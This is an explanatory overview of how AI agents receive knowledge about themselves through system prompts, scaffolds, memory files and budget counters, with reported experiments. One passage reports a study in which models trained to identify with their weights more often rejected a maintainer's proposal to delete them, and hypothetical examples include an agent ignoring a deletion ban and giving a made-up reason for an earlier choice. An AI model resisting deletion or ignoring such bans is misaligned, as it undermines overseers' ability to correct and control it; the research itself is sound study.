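# Self-descriptions in AI agents' prompts, scaffolds and memory files

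## What does an agent need to know about itself, and where can that knowledge be kept?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reads text, chooses an action such as running a command or opening a file, and sees the result. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that the time such agents can keep working grew from minutes to hours within two years. Besides facts about the job, an agent working that long needs facts about itself, such as its role, what it is allowed to access or change, how much money it has left, and what it did yesterday. Developers supply most of these facts as text in instructions, lists of tools, and files of notes. Researchers disagree about whether such text is enough, or whether agents on long tasks will need a working model of themselves that the network has learned.

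Suppose a company has an agent move its customer database from an old server to a new one, over three days from Monday to Wednesday. There are forty tables to copy and check. The agent has $300 to spend. It may read the old server but not delete anything there, and on Monday morning it promises the finance manager to leave the billing table alone until Wednesday, when the month's invoices will have gone out. (The company and its numbers are invented.)

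### The loop and its parts

A language model is a neural network, and its weights are the numbers set by training. They hold the knowledge the model has available for every job, such as English, the database language SQL, and how migrations usually go wrong. The weights do not change while the agent works. Developers could in principle keep training the model on the job, but the forum essay *When Memories Get Good* explains that attempts to do so today usually make the network forget older skills, and that a day's work yields too little data to teach it much.

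Everything else has to arrive through the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can read when it produces its next output. The scaffold, often called a harness, is the software that fills this window, runs the tools and stores the files. It usually opens the window with a system prompt, text from the developer or operator. It may also load a memory file that survives between sessions, which the agent reads and often writes to.

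*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the procedure that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, follows. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from general instructions, tool definitions, a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, a note of the current folder, and then the user's request. The model responds with either a closing message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This can repeat hundreds of times. Every request is stateless, meaning that the server can answer it without having stored the earlier conversation, so Codex sends the session's history each time. When the text exceeds a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

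If the company closes the session on Monday evening and opens a new one on Tuesday, the agent knows SQL as well as before, but it doesn't know that a migration is under way unless the scaffold gives it Monday's notes. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) says that each new session "begins with partial amnesia". In discussing identity, *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) argues that because the model sees only its current input, anything that persists about the agent has to be rebuilt from traces outside the model. The paper also distinguishes what an agent has stored from what is active. A privacy rule in a memory store does nothing until the scaffold puts it where it can affect the next output.

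### The lost word

The same problem can occur within a single conversation, as in a game of Hangman, where the host thinks of a word and the player guesses letters. A model hosting the game may well choose a word in its private reasoning, the working text it produces before it answers. Standard chat interfaces then discard that reasoning. At the next turn, the conversation shows that the model agreed to host but doesn't include the word, so the model has to invent one that fits.

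*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model hosting the game using only the public conversation cannot stay reliably consistent without revealing the secret word. Suppose the board shows ?A?E and the player guesses G. The host should fill in the first letter if the word is GAME, but say that G is not in the word if it is LAKE. The model's input is identical in both cases, so the probabilities of its possible answers are identical too, and they cannot be right for both words.

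They then tested four open-weight models, playing fifty games for each combination of model and set-up. After four turns they split the conversation into branches. In one they asked for the word, and in the others they asked about five candidates that all fitted the board, including the revealed word. A host passed if it had kept its word secret until then and confirmed that word and no other. The plain models passed in 2 to 12% of games. Four existing memory systems did no better (0 to 14%), because they store and search the public conversation, which never contained the word. They also gave the models a private block of notes, which the scaffold put back into the system prompt at every turn. When the scaffold also forced the model to rewrite the notes each turn, the pass rate was 76 to 100%, and the notes were typically under 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

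The model loses its earlier reasoning because of the interface, and some interfaces now preserve it. According to Bolin, Codex sends the earlier reasoning back to the model in encrypted form. The models tested by Baldelli and colleagues passed 82 to 98% of games when they kept all their reasoning, at roughly ten times the length. Both approaches still rely on feeding past reasoning back to the model. Notes do not always solve the problem either. In a second task, where the model plays a patient with a hidden disease, one of the four models tended to give the diagnosis away and stayed at 20% or below with every kind of notes.

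The migration agent is in the host's position whenever it makes a decision without writing down why. Suppose it decides on Monday to migrate the orders table last, because shops are still adding to it, but records only the sequence of work. If the manager asks on Tuesday why that table comes last, the agent may well give a plausible reason that isn't the one it had.

### Six kinds of self-knowledge

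An agent on a long job needs at least the following.

| Kind | In the migration | Could it be in the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and role | It is the migration agent and reports to the operations manager | A general identity, yes; this week's role, only with special training |
| Tools and permissions | It has a database client and may not delete from the old server | Skill with the tool, yes; this job's permissions, no |
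| Remaining resources | $112 of the $300 is left on Tuesday at noon | No |
| Abilities | It writes copying scripts well and often gets date formats wrong | Largely, yes |
| History and progress | It has copied and checked 23 of 40 tables | No |
| Commitments | It will leave billing alone until Wednesday | A standing rule, yes; Monday's promise, no |

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) shows experimentally that a model's weights can hold a self-conception, meaning what the model's "I" refers to and which changes that thing would survive. The researchers trained five open-weight models on 1,200 short question-and-answer pairs for each of five self-conceptions. One set taught the model that it is its weight file, for example, and another that it is the running process. The pairs contained no wishes, plans or value judgments. The researchers then presented the models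 with a maintainer who proposed to end one feature of the model's deployment. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the untrained versions did. For models trained to identify with their goal, the increase was only 8 points when the goal was at stake. Resistance to changes in other features mostly fell. Training a model on statements about what it is can therefore guide choices that the training never demonstrated.

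An agent's weights may not hold full knowledge of its abilities, even though most of those abilities come from the weights. An agent can have an ability without knowing that it does. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for self-knowledge in language models as growing where it comes from behaviour, such as tests of whether a model can predict its own answers, and as sparse where it comes from looking inside the network. Abilities also depend on the scaffold. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, discuss Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and saves each new skill as a small program in a library. Its weights were fixed before it saved those skills, so they cannot contain a list of them.

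The "no" entries in the table are for facts that did not exist when training ended, so the network could not have learned them. Training could have taught the model to check the balance, but not what the balance would be on Tuesday. Permissions are slightly different. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the scaffold typically holds and enforces permissions, stopping rules and retry limits, and that the model can take account of them only when the scaffold writes them into its input. The migration agent might therefore have its delete command blocked even though nothing in its input had said that deletion was forbidden.

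The weights are often a poor place to keep a fact, even when they could hold it. Changing one fact means retraining or editing the network, which risks side effects elsewhere, as Zhou and colleagues note. The same weights may also serve millions of users whose facts differ. Even an agent with an excellent learned model of itself would therefore have to read its balance from a counter. How the network handles such facts once it receives them is still disputed.

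### The two positions

A self-description is any text in an agent's input or files that states something about the agent. A self-model is a representation of itself that a system holds and uses to predict and steer its own behaviour. Self-knowledge is integrated if its parts are used together and a change in one leads to corrections in the others. Suppose an agent learns on Tuesday that its new server is half as fast as planned. In an integrated self-model, this would change its forecast of how many tables it can finish, its estimate of the money it needs, and its confidence that it can leave billing until Wednesday and still finish on time. If a file records each of these on a separate line, all three lines stay wrong until someone notices and corrects them.

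The case for a learned, integrated self-model is that no designer can foresee every combination of facts about itself that an agent will need during a task lasting days or months. In brains, signals about the body's state and past errors constantly reach the circuits that choose actions. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* contrasts this with agents whose scaffold passes such information to the network through a narrow channel of text. The designer has to guess which variables matter, and small changes of format can change what the agent does. Liu and van der Schaar add that fixed, human-designed routines for self-assessment and learning stop working well when the tasks shift or the agent outgrows them. Bennett, in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, links long-range trust and planning to a self that can commit to its future conduct, which is roughly what the finance manager is relying on. Xing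 and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim in *Critique of Agent Model*, arguing that genuine agency requires goals, identity and self-regulation inside the system itself, and that a scaffold cannot assemble them from outside. If all this is right, training on ever longer tasks should reward networks that keep track of themselves, even if nobody sets out to build a self-model.

None of three related theorems shows that an agent must model itself. Conant and Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, which might seem to apply to an agent that manages its own spending. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the 1970 theorem shows only that a certain kind of regulator, under strong assumptions, must behave deterministically. They prove that agents that pursue goals with enough flexibility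 must have learned a predictive model of their environment. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a broader version of the 1970 claim, but the model is again of the environment, is something an observer ascribes to the system, and may be trivial. A learned world model might still come to include the agent's own budget and habits.

The case for keeping this knowledge in text starts from an example that Zhou and colleagues borrow from the psychologist Donald Norman. A shopping list replaces the hard task of recalling with the easy one of recognising, without enlarging anyone's memory. They argue that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability have come from similar changes around the model, with its weights left unchanged. On this view, a capable network needs no special faculty for thinking about itself. If the balance, the speed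 of the server and the promise are all on one page, the network will combine them as it combines facts about anything else. Hangman is good evidence for this view, since agents with a few dozen words of notes did what the plain models could not.

Text also has advantages that a learned self-model would give up. The operations manager can open the memory file and correct a mistake, whereas *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* lists integrated agents as harder to constrain and audit. *When Memories Get Good* roughly calculates how long the room for notes would last. An agent that has a million-token window, keeps half of it free for work and adds 10,000 tokens of notes a day can go on for fifty days, by which time a better model may be available to compress the notes. The essay's author admits that the numbers are made up and that current models are not very good at writing or using such notes,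 but expects both skills to improve with training.

The position paper *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* proposes combining memory outside the weights, for quick adaptation, with training, for slow, stable changes in ability. That division is sensible, but it doesn't settle the main disagreement, because someone or something still has to fit the newly stored facts together before the next round of training.

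### What the text would have to do

Written self-descriptions can replace an integrated self-model only if five conditions hold. Any one of them can fail even when the other four are met.

1. The text is true. The memory file lists 23 tables as checked, but for two of them the agent only counted the rows.
2. It is present when needed. The promise about billing is in a file that the agent does not open before it starts copying. Compaction can do the same damage within a session: *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* warns that it erases state and constraints silently.
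3. The model acts on it. The ban on deleting is in plain view in the system prompt, and the agent tries to clear space on the old server anyway.
4. Its pieces are used together, which at the least means that they have to reach the model at the same step. The agent has read that $112 is left and that 17 tables remain, and still plans a full re-check that would cost $150.
5. It is kept up to date. Finance postpones the invoices to Thursday, and the file still gives Wednesday.

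A self-model in the weights would have to pass most of the same tests, and training does not guarantee that it would pass them. Hao and Ho trained five competing answers to the question "What is the model?" into copies of the same networks, and each answer changed what the copies chose.

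## What do the prompts and files of deployed agents say about the agent?

Suppose the company in the migration example runs its agent on Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research. Before the operations manager types the first request, the scaffold assembles a lot of text about who the agent is, which tools it has, what project it is working on and what it noted in earlier sessions.

### What one agent loads at start-up

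According to Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly*, the Hermes scaffold builds the system prompt in three parts. The first opens with a character file called SOUL.md. The sample file begins "You are Hermes, an AI assistant created by Nous Research" and describes the agent as an expert software engineer. Without this file, Hermes uses a built-in identity that is mostly about how to write replies. Instructions on using tools, such as when to search old conversations, come next.

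The second part covers the job. It contains any instructions from the operator and a project file, often named AGENTS.md, with the commands and conventions for the agent's working folder. The third part holds what the agent saved in earlier sessions, in a memory file (MEMORY.md) and a profile of the user (USER.md). It ends with scaffold-generated lines giving the time, the session, the model and its provider, the machine and the current folder. The prompt also has an index of skills, which are written procedures the agent can open when needed. The model receives the tool definitions as a separate list alongside the system prompt.

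The only resource counters here are in the headings of the memory file and the user profile. The example memory heading in Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* reads "67% — 1,474/2,200 chars", which shows the agent when it has to make room. The migration agent would see that its notes are two-thirds full, but it would see its $300 budget only if someone had written it down. The notes are also short. If they held only the state of the forty tables, each table would get 55 characters.

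The scaffold builds this prompt once and doesn't change it until the next session or compaction. This saves time and money because a provider can reuse earlier computation when a request begins with exactly the same text as the one before. But it also means that the memory block shows the notes as they stood at the start of the session. If the agent saves on Tuesday afternoon that it has checked 23 tables, the file on disk changes at once, but the prompt still has the morning's number. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* addresses complaints that result from this, such as one that an agent was told the user's name and "acted like it never heard it".

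The damage should usually be small, because the newer fact also appears later in the conversation. But on chat apps, a Hermes session can run for weeks, and only compaction refreshes the notes. The scaffold does send corrections for a few facts. For example, it checks at every turn whether the list of skills has changed, and if so, it attaches a short note to the user's message.

### The wording

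Labs write some self-descriptions themselves. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the system prompt for its chat apps, gives the model its name, its place in the product range, and the end of June 2026 as the date after which its knowledge is unreliable. Anthropic also warns the model that users can switch models mid-conversation, so earlier messages claiming to come from a different model "may be accurate". Without that warning, the model might well read the other model's replies as its own mistakes.

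The model could not have learned some of these facts in training. The prompt for another model, Claude Opus 5, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, says that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models in June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on July 1. This happened after the model's training data ended, and the prompt adds that Claude "knows about them only from this notice".

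The models also read text that isn't in the published prompts. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about a conversation-ending tool that the published text doesn't mention. The model described the rules for using it and said they came from one of several blocks that the app adds depending on which features are on.

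OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can use through chat apps, has a more dramatic character file. Its *SOUL.md template* starts with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Further down it reads "Each session, you wake up fresh", which fairly describes how the agent works. Under the template, the agent is welcome to rewrite the file as it learns who it is, and should tell the user when it does.

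In Hermes, the user writes the character file and the agent keeps its notes elsewhere. Nous Research's *Personality & SOUL.md* also lists ready-made personalities, including a pirate and a hard-boiled detective, which the user can switch on with one command. Switching personalities is far easier than the training Hao and Ho used to change a model's self-conception, but a new voice is also a much smaller change.

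LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, uses the most cautious wording. In the standard instructions it puts around the memory file, it warns the model that the contents "may be outdated, incorrect, or written by someone other than the current user". It tells the agent to favor the user's message, and anything the agent has verified using its tools, over memory that conflicts with them. Hermes puts no such warning around SOUL.md, and it introduces project files by telling the agent to follow them.

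LangChain's wrapper instructs the agent to treat saved text as reference material, but also to save what users tell it about its role, for example that it is a web researcher. At the next session, the agent is therefore supposed to treat the description of its own role as reference material.

### Who writes each text, and how it can become false

The table describes the texts in Hermes, with Anthropic's published prompt added for comparison.

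| Text | Who writes it | When the model gets it | Who can change it | Size limit | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's system prompt (Claude apps) | Anthropic | Start of each conversation | Anthropic | None stated | Anthropic releases a newer model |
| Tool definitions | Developers | With the system prompt | Developers; users can switch tools off | None stated | A listed tool has stopped working |
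| Character file (SOUL.md) | The user, from a starter file | Start of session | The user | At least 20,000 characters by default, more for models with large windows | The model lacks an ability that the file claims |
| Project file (AGENTS.md) | The project's developers | Start of session; files in subfolders later | Anyone who can edit the project | Same as SOUL.md | Someone renames a folder or command |
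| Memory file (MEMORY.md) | The agent | Copy made at start of session | The agent and the user | 2,200 characters | The facts change, or the agent noted them wrongly |
| User profile (USER.md) | The agent | Copy made at start of session | The agent and the user | 1,375 characters | The user changes jobs |
| Time, model and machine | The scaffold | Start of session | The scaffold | A few lines | The session is still running the next day |
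| Memory and profile counters | The scaffold | Start of session | The scaffold | One line each | The agent saves another note |

Text that the scaffold generates is the easiest to keep true, because it comes from the same settings that control the agent. For instance, if the user turns off both the memory file and the user profile, Hermes removes the memory tool from the tool list and its instructions from the prompt, so the prompt doesn't describe a tool the model cannot use.

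Files that people and agents write have no such link to the facts, and several writers make this worse. Nous Research warns against running two agents on one memory folder, because each would build on the other's entries until the notes were something neither had written. Users can choose to approve every note, but by default the agent saves notes without asking, including during a background review after it replies.

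Character files are harder to judge because many of their sentences are instructions phrased as descriptions. "You are a pragmatic senior engineer with strong taste", from a sample SOUL.md, is an instruction to behave that way, and it works if the model does. But calling the agent a database expert is also a claim about its ability. Nobody has to check that claim before adding it to the prompt, and an agent that relied on it might skip a test it needed to run.

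### How designs differ

Some agents use far less text. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven coding agents, including Hermes and OpenClaw. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines long. It has one prompt template, one tool (the command line) and no memory beyond the current session's history. It stops when it reaches a limit on cost or steps. At the other extreme, Claude Code has 43 tools and loads some of their definitions only when needed, while Codex lets the agent maintain its own notes across sessions.

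On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, Mini-SWE-Agent nevertheless scores in the same range as agents with a thousand times as much code, although the scores come from different models and dates. So an agent can do well on single programming tasks with almost no written self-description. Those tasks are much shorter than a three-day migration, and they don't require the agent to keep any promises.

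Barbaste and colleagues had also examined eight of the systems three months earlier, and found that developers were moving rules about behaviour from the prompt into configuration settings. A likely reason is in OpenClaw's *System prompt*, which describes the safety rules in the prompt as advisory and recommends tool policies, approvals and isolation for enforcement. A ban on deletion in the settings works even if the model ignores it. OpenClaw's agent can edit much of its own configuration, but the tool it uses for this blocks changes to the settings that govern approval of commands.

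Agents can also hand part of a job to a helper, which may receive less of the start-up text. Hermes gives helpers the built-in identity instead of the user's SOUL.md. OpenClaw gives them only two of the start-up files, AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md, which contains notes on tools. If the migration agent ran on OpenClaw and had recorded its promise about the billing table only in MEMORY.md, a helper copying tables would not see the promise.

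Scaffolds can also cut text from long files before the model sees them. OpenClaw shortens any start-up file over 12,000 characters by default, and limits all start-up files together to 60,000 characters. The full file stays on disk, but the agent sees the missing part only if it opens the file. Hermes cuts the middle out of an oversized file.

### How much of the text is about the agent

Nous Research sorts the files by subject. SOUL.md is about the agent, USER.md is about the user, AGENTS.md is about the project, and MEMORY.md is for what the agent has learned. MEMORY.md contains little about the agent itself. The three entries in the sample memory block record that the user's project is a web service, that the machine runs Ubuntu, and that the user likes concise responses. They are labelled "your personal notes", but the only fact about the agent is the counter. Other sample entries do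 record the agent's history, such as a database migration it finished in January.

Of the six kinds of self-knowledge the migration agent needs, Hermes has an obvious place for identity, tools and history, but not for commitments. The guidance on what not to save could even rule out Monday's promise, since Nous Research advises against keeping details that matter only to one session, and LangChain against keeping temporary information and one-time requests. These rules are sensible for an assistant that might otherwise fill its notes with trivia, but most promises are temporary too, and on a long job they matter until someone has kept them.

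The evidence about project files is much better. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 of them from 1,925 open-source repositories (a project's code and its history). The files were for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, and their median length ranged from 336 words for Codex to 535 for Copilot. The researchers sorted the contents into sixteen types of instruction, and one file could contain several.

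| Subject of the instructions | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Implementation details | 70.8% |
| Architecture of the software | 68.1% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |

All five subjects concern the project and the code the agent should write for it. Project files can also set out the agent's role and its rules for using tools, but they mainly describe the project it works on. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also found that developers tend to add to these files in small steps and seldom delete anything, so statements that are no longer true can easily stay in them.

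### Whether project files help

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether these files make coding agents more successful. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Qwen Code, and Codex with two different models. Each agent was given 300 tasks from popular repositories that had no project file, and 138 tasks from twelve less-known repositories whose developers had written one. The agents tried every task without a file and with one written by a language model, and they also tried the 138 tasks with the developers' own files. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests.

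The generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the popular repositories (p = 0.87) and by 2% on the others (p = 0.37), and the developers' files raised it by 2.4% (p = 0.21). None of these differences was statistically significant, but the success rate was significantly higher with the developers' files than with the generated ones (p = 0.038). Generated files raised the cost per task by 20 to 23%, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

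The agents acted on the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, repeatedly ran commands to find and read the project file even though the scaffold had already put its full text in the context window.

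The second experiment is smaller but looks more closely at why agents fail. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, from three repositories. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times under each of three conditions, for 288 usable runs.

| Condition | Claude Code, tasks passed | Codex, tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| No project file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
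| Whole file always in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic files to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Chance could easily produce these differences. But with so few tasks, the experiment would have detected even a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. Khatri estimates that it would take 120 to 200 tasks to reliably detect a 10-point difference.

Khatri also examined attempts that narrowly failed and found that the agents lacked skill more than information. In one task, the agent should have renewed a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure instead. In a follow-up test on two such tasks, adding the project file never turned a failure into a success.

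The file did change how Claude Code worked on one repository, where it warned that the full test suite took over twenty minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with the file in the prompt, and 1.67 times when it could open the file as needed. Attempts with the warning also took about 24% less time. This result rests on five tasks and Khatri found it only after the fact, but it makes sense because an agent would be slow to learn this by trial. It also shows that project files don't always add to the work, and Khatri cites an earlier experiment by Lulla and colleagues in which such files made Codex agents faster.

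The two experiments are fairly good evidence that a typical project file does little to help agents succeed at Python tasks of this size. Both used only Python, which Gloaguen and colleagues note is common in training data, so the models may already have known much of what the files contained. The experiments are only indirect evidence about self-description, because the files mostly describe repositories. Neither experiment withheld a fact about the agent itself, such as its remaining budget or a promise it had made.

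### Looking instead of reading

One explanation for the weak effect is that agents can find many of these facts by inspecting their surroundings. Most of the generated files, and eight of the twelve that developers had written, included an overview of the repository. Gloaguen and colleagues found that these overviews did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps an agent took to reach a file that the real fix had changed. An agent can list the folders and search the code in a few commands, and Barbaste and colleagues found that the eleven agents locate code with ordinary search tools rather than a specially prepared index of its meaning. This explanation fits the findings that the overviews did not help and the warning about slow tests did, but it cannot be the whole explanation, given the failures of skill that Khatri found.

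Agents can also inspect themselves, which gives them a third source of self-knowledge besides text and training. OpenClaw's prompt includes the user's time zone but not the current time, which the agent gets by calling a status tool. The prompt also points the agent to its own documentation and source code, and suggests running a status command before asking the user. Hermes keeps all past conversations in a database that the agent can search, and the search returns the original messages rather than summaries. These facts can't go stale the way a note can, because the agent looks them up when it needs them.

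For the migration agent, inspection works well for some kinds of self-knowledge and badly for others. It can count the tables on the new server to see how far it has got, and it can look up its spending if the provider allows it. It could find out whether it may delete data from the old server by trying, but if nobody had blocked deletion, the attempt would destroy data. A search would find the promise to the finance manager in an old conversation, but the agent's instructions or training would have to prompt it to search for promises before it copies the billing table.

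## Does telling an agent its remaining budget change what it does?

A budget should be the easiest kind of self-knowledge to supply as text. An agent can count its past tool calls if they are all still in the context window, but it can't learn from them what a call costs or how many the operator will allow. The scaffold handles every call, so it can keep an exact count and add it to the prompt.

Some providers now tell the agent its remaining budget automatically. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a setting that gives Claude a token budget for a whole job, such as 64,000 tokens, and inserts a countdown throughout the conversation. The budget is advisory, so it works only if the model responds to the countdown. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes a related feature that reports how much room is left in the context window after each tool call.

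### Searching with and without a count

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested agents on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent web research. The agents had one tool for searching and one for reading pages, each with its own limit on calls. When the researchers raised both limits from 30 to 100 for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, its average number of searches rose only from 13.77 to 14.24, and its accuracy rose from 10.5% to 12.6%. The agent typically stopped with most of its calls unused, either because it had an answer that seemed good enough or because it was stuck.

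This makes sense because the agent got no running count, and an agent that cannot see its limit has no reason to behave differently when the limit changes.

The researchers then added a Budget Tracker. After every tool result, the scaffold inserts a few lines of text listing how many calls to each tool the agent has used and how many remain. The prompt also explains at the start what the agent should do at each budget level. With at least 70% left, it should send three to five varied searches at once. With 10% to 30% left, it should send one focused search. Below 10%, it should avoid the depleted tool, and give no answer if it is still unsure and cannot search any more.

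| Model and task | Limit on calls | Success without tracker | Success with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, web research (BrowseComp) | 100 per tool | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, web research (BrowseComp) | 100 per tool | 12.2% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, retail customer service | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, retail customer service | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, programming (SWE-bench Verified) | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
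| Gemini 3 Flash, programming (SWE-bench Verified) | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

The gains in web research were small, from 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points across three models and three sets of questions, and some were no larger than the variation between runs. The gain in programming was much larger, although the agents with and without the tracker made almost the same number of calls (averaging 45.7 and 46.0, with a limit of 50) and cost about the same. The agent without the tracker was probably often still working when it hit the limit, while the agent with the tracker submitted in time. That would also explain why the gain shrank when the limit rose to 70.

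Liu and colleagues report that the tracker cut costs by 31.3% at similar accuracy, but they were comparing a tracker agent limited to 10 calls per tool with a plain agent limited to 100. With both limited to 10, the tracker agent was more accurate (12.8% against 10.3%) but cost more per question (6.8 cents against 5.2). So the tracker mostly helped the agent answer more questions correctly within a given limit, and the savings came from lowering the limit.

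The agents received the count and the advice together, so it is also unclear how much each contributed to the benefit. The migration agent might benefit less from a line saying only that $112 is left.

### Planning around the count

The same researchers built a fuller system, BATS, that uses the count to plan. It first sorts a question's clues into those that help find candidate answers and those that only help check them. It keeps a checklist of steps and records how much of the budget each one used. When the agent proposes an answer, BATS checks it against every clue and then decides, given the remaining budget, whether to accept it, keep going, or try another approach. It makes new attempts until one tool's allowance runs out, and a model then picks the best answer.

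With Gemini 2.5 Pro, BATS answered 24.6% of BrowseComp questions correctly, about twice as many as the plain agent. But it made 87 searches per question instead of 14, and cost about $1.10 per question instead of 10 cents. When it stopped at the first answer that passed its checks, accuracy was 18.7%. Without planning or checking either, accuracy was 14.6%, the same as with the tracker alone. Planning and checking therefore added about four points, and using the rest of the budget for further attempts added about six.

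A fairer comparison lets the plain agent spend more too, by answering each question many times and taking the most common answer. On a Chinese-language set of questions, BATS passed 37% accuracy at about 23 cents per question, while the plain agent needed over 50 cents for a similar result. This is good evidence that planning around a known budget improves results beyond what the extra spending alone would achieve.

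### Leaving the sum to the model

A scaffold could also give the agent the facts from which to work out its remaining budget. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, compared the two approaches. They gave six open-weight models 500 questions and an imaginary $10,000 to spend on web searches, and varied the price of a search. Both prompts stated the price, the total budget and the number of searches so far. Only one of them also stated how many searches were left, which is

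searches left = (10,000 − price × searches made) ÷ price, rounded down.

At $50 a search, a model that has made 120 searches has spent $6,000 and can afford 80 more. The scaffold did not enforce the limit, so the models had to stop on their own.

When the prompt stated the remaining budget, most of the six models searched less as the price of searching rose, but they still tended to overspend. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to the budget. Two small or mid-sized models, from the Llama and Mistral families, barely reacted to the price. When the models had to work out the remaining budget themselves, all six failed to control their spending.

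The arithmetic is easy, so it probably isn't the whole problem. The printed prompt puts the decision before the reasoning, so a model that doesn't think before answering has little chance to do the sum in time. These models are also much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. Still, the result supports having the scaffold do any calculation it can and give the agent the answer. It also shows that a model can spend too much even when given a correct count.

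The models were also bad at choosing which questions to search on. An agent with 80 searches for 200 questions should save them for the questions where searching helps most. The models' choices matched that ideal only weakly, and the match got worse as the budget grew. Wu and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the models' internal activations to predict which questions a model couldn't answer well without searching. Giving searches to the questions the classifier ranked highest improved results on average. So the activations contained useful information about when a search was needed, but the models didn't fully use it when deciding whether to search.

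### Forecasting what the rest will cost

A counter can show how much budget remains, but whether that is enough depends on what the rest of the task will cost. At noon on Tuesday, the migration agent has spent $188 of its $300 and finished 23 of 40 tables. The scaffold can report that $112 is left, and it could also make a crude forecast from the average cost so far. At $8.17 per table ($188 ÷ 23), the remaining 17 tables should cost about $139, which is $27 more than is left.

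But suppose $50 of the spending went on writing the copying scripts, which the agent won't have to do again. Then copying each table cost ($188 − $50) ÷ 23 = $6. The remaining 17 should cost $102, and the job fits the budget with $10 to spare. Making that correction requires some understanding of the work, which a spending counter doesn't provide.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could make such forecasts on four kinds of task: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that need several searches, SWE-bench programming tasks, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage. Each model first worked through the tasks. The researchers then replayed each model's recorded runs to it one turn at a time, told it how much it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible.

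For runs that ended in success, a range scored zero if it missed the true remaining cost. Otherwise the score was

1 − (width of the range ÷ true remaining cost),

with a minimum of zero. If the rest of the migration does turn out to cost $102, possible forecasts would score as follows.

| Forecast on Tuesday at noon | Score |
|---|---|
| $95 to $110 | 1 − 15/102 = 0.85 |
| $60 to $140 | 1 − 80/102 = 0.22 |
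| $70 to $90 | 0, because the true cost is higher |
| Impossible | 0, because the agent would have finished |

The third error was the typical one. In all twenty combinations of model and task, the models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. They already had a count of what they had used, so a better counter would not have fixed this. Liu and colleagues also note that models often underestimate how much they use.

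Models that were better at a task were not much better at forecasting its cost. On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks (71.9%), but its predicted ranges contained the true cost only 30.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant solved 57.8%, and its ranges contained the true cost 44.3% of the time. *BAGEN* reports a weak correlation of about 0.35 between success and budget awareness, but in one place it measures budget awareness by how often the ranges contained the true cost, and in another by how well models judged whether they would finish.

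In the warehouse, the models usually predicted their storage use better than simple extrapolation did, especially early on. For money, extrapolation was often about as good. So a scaffold could reasonably print its own estimate next to the balance, as long as the agent can override it when past spending predicts future spending poorly, as with the copying scripts.

### Stopping early, and training

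Models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Predictions of success dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

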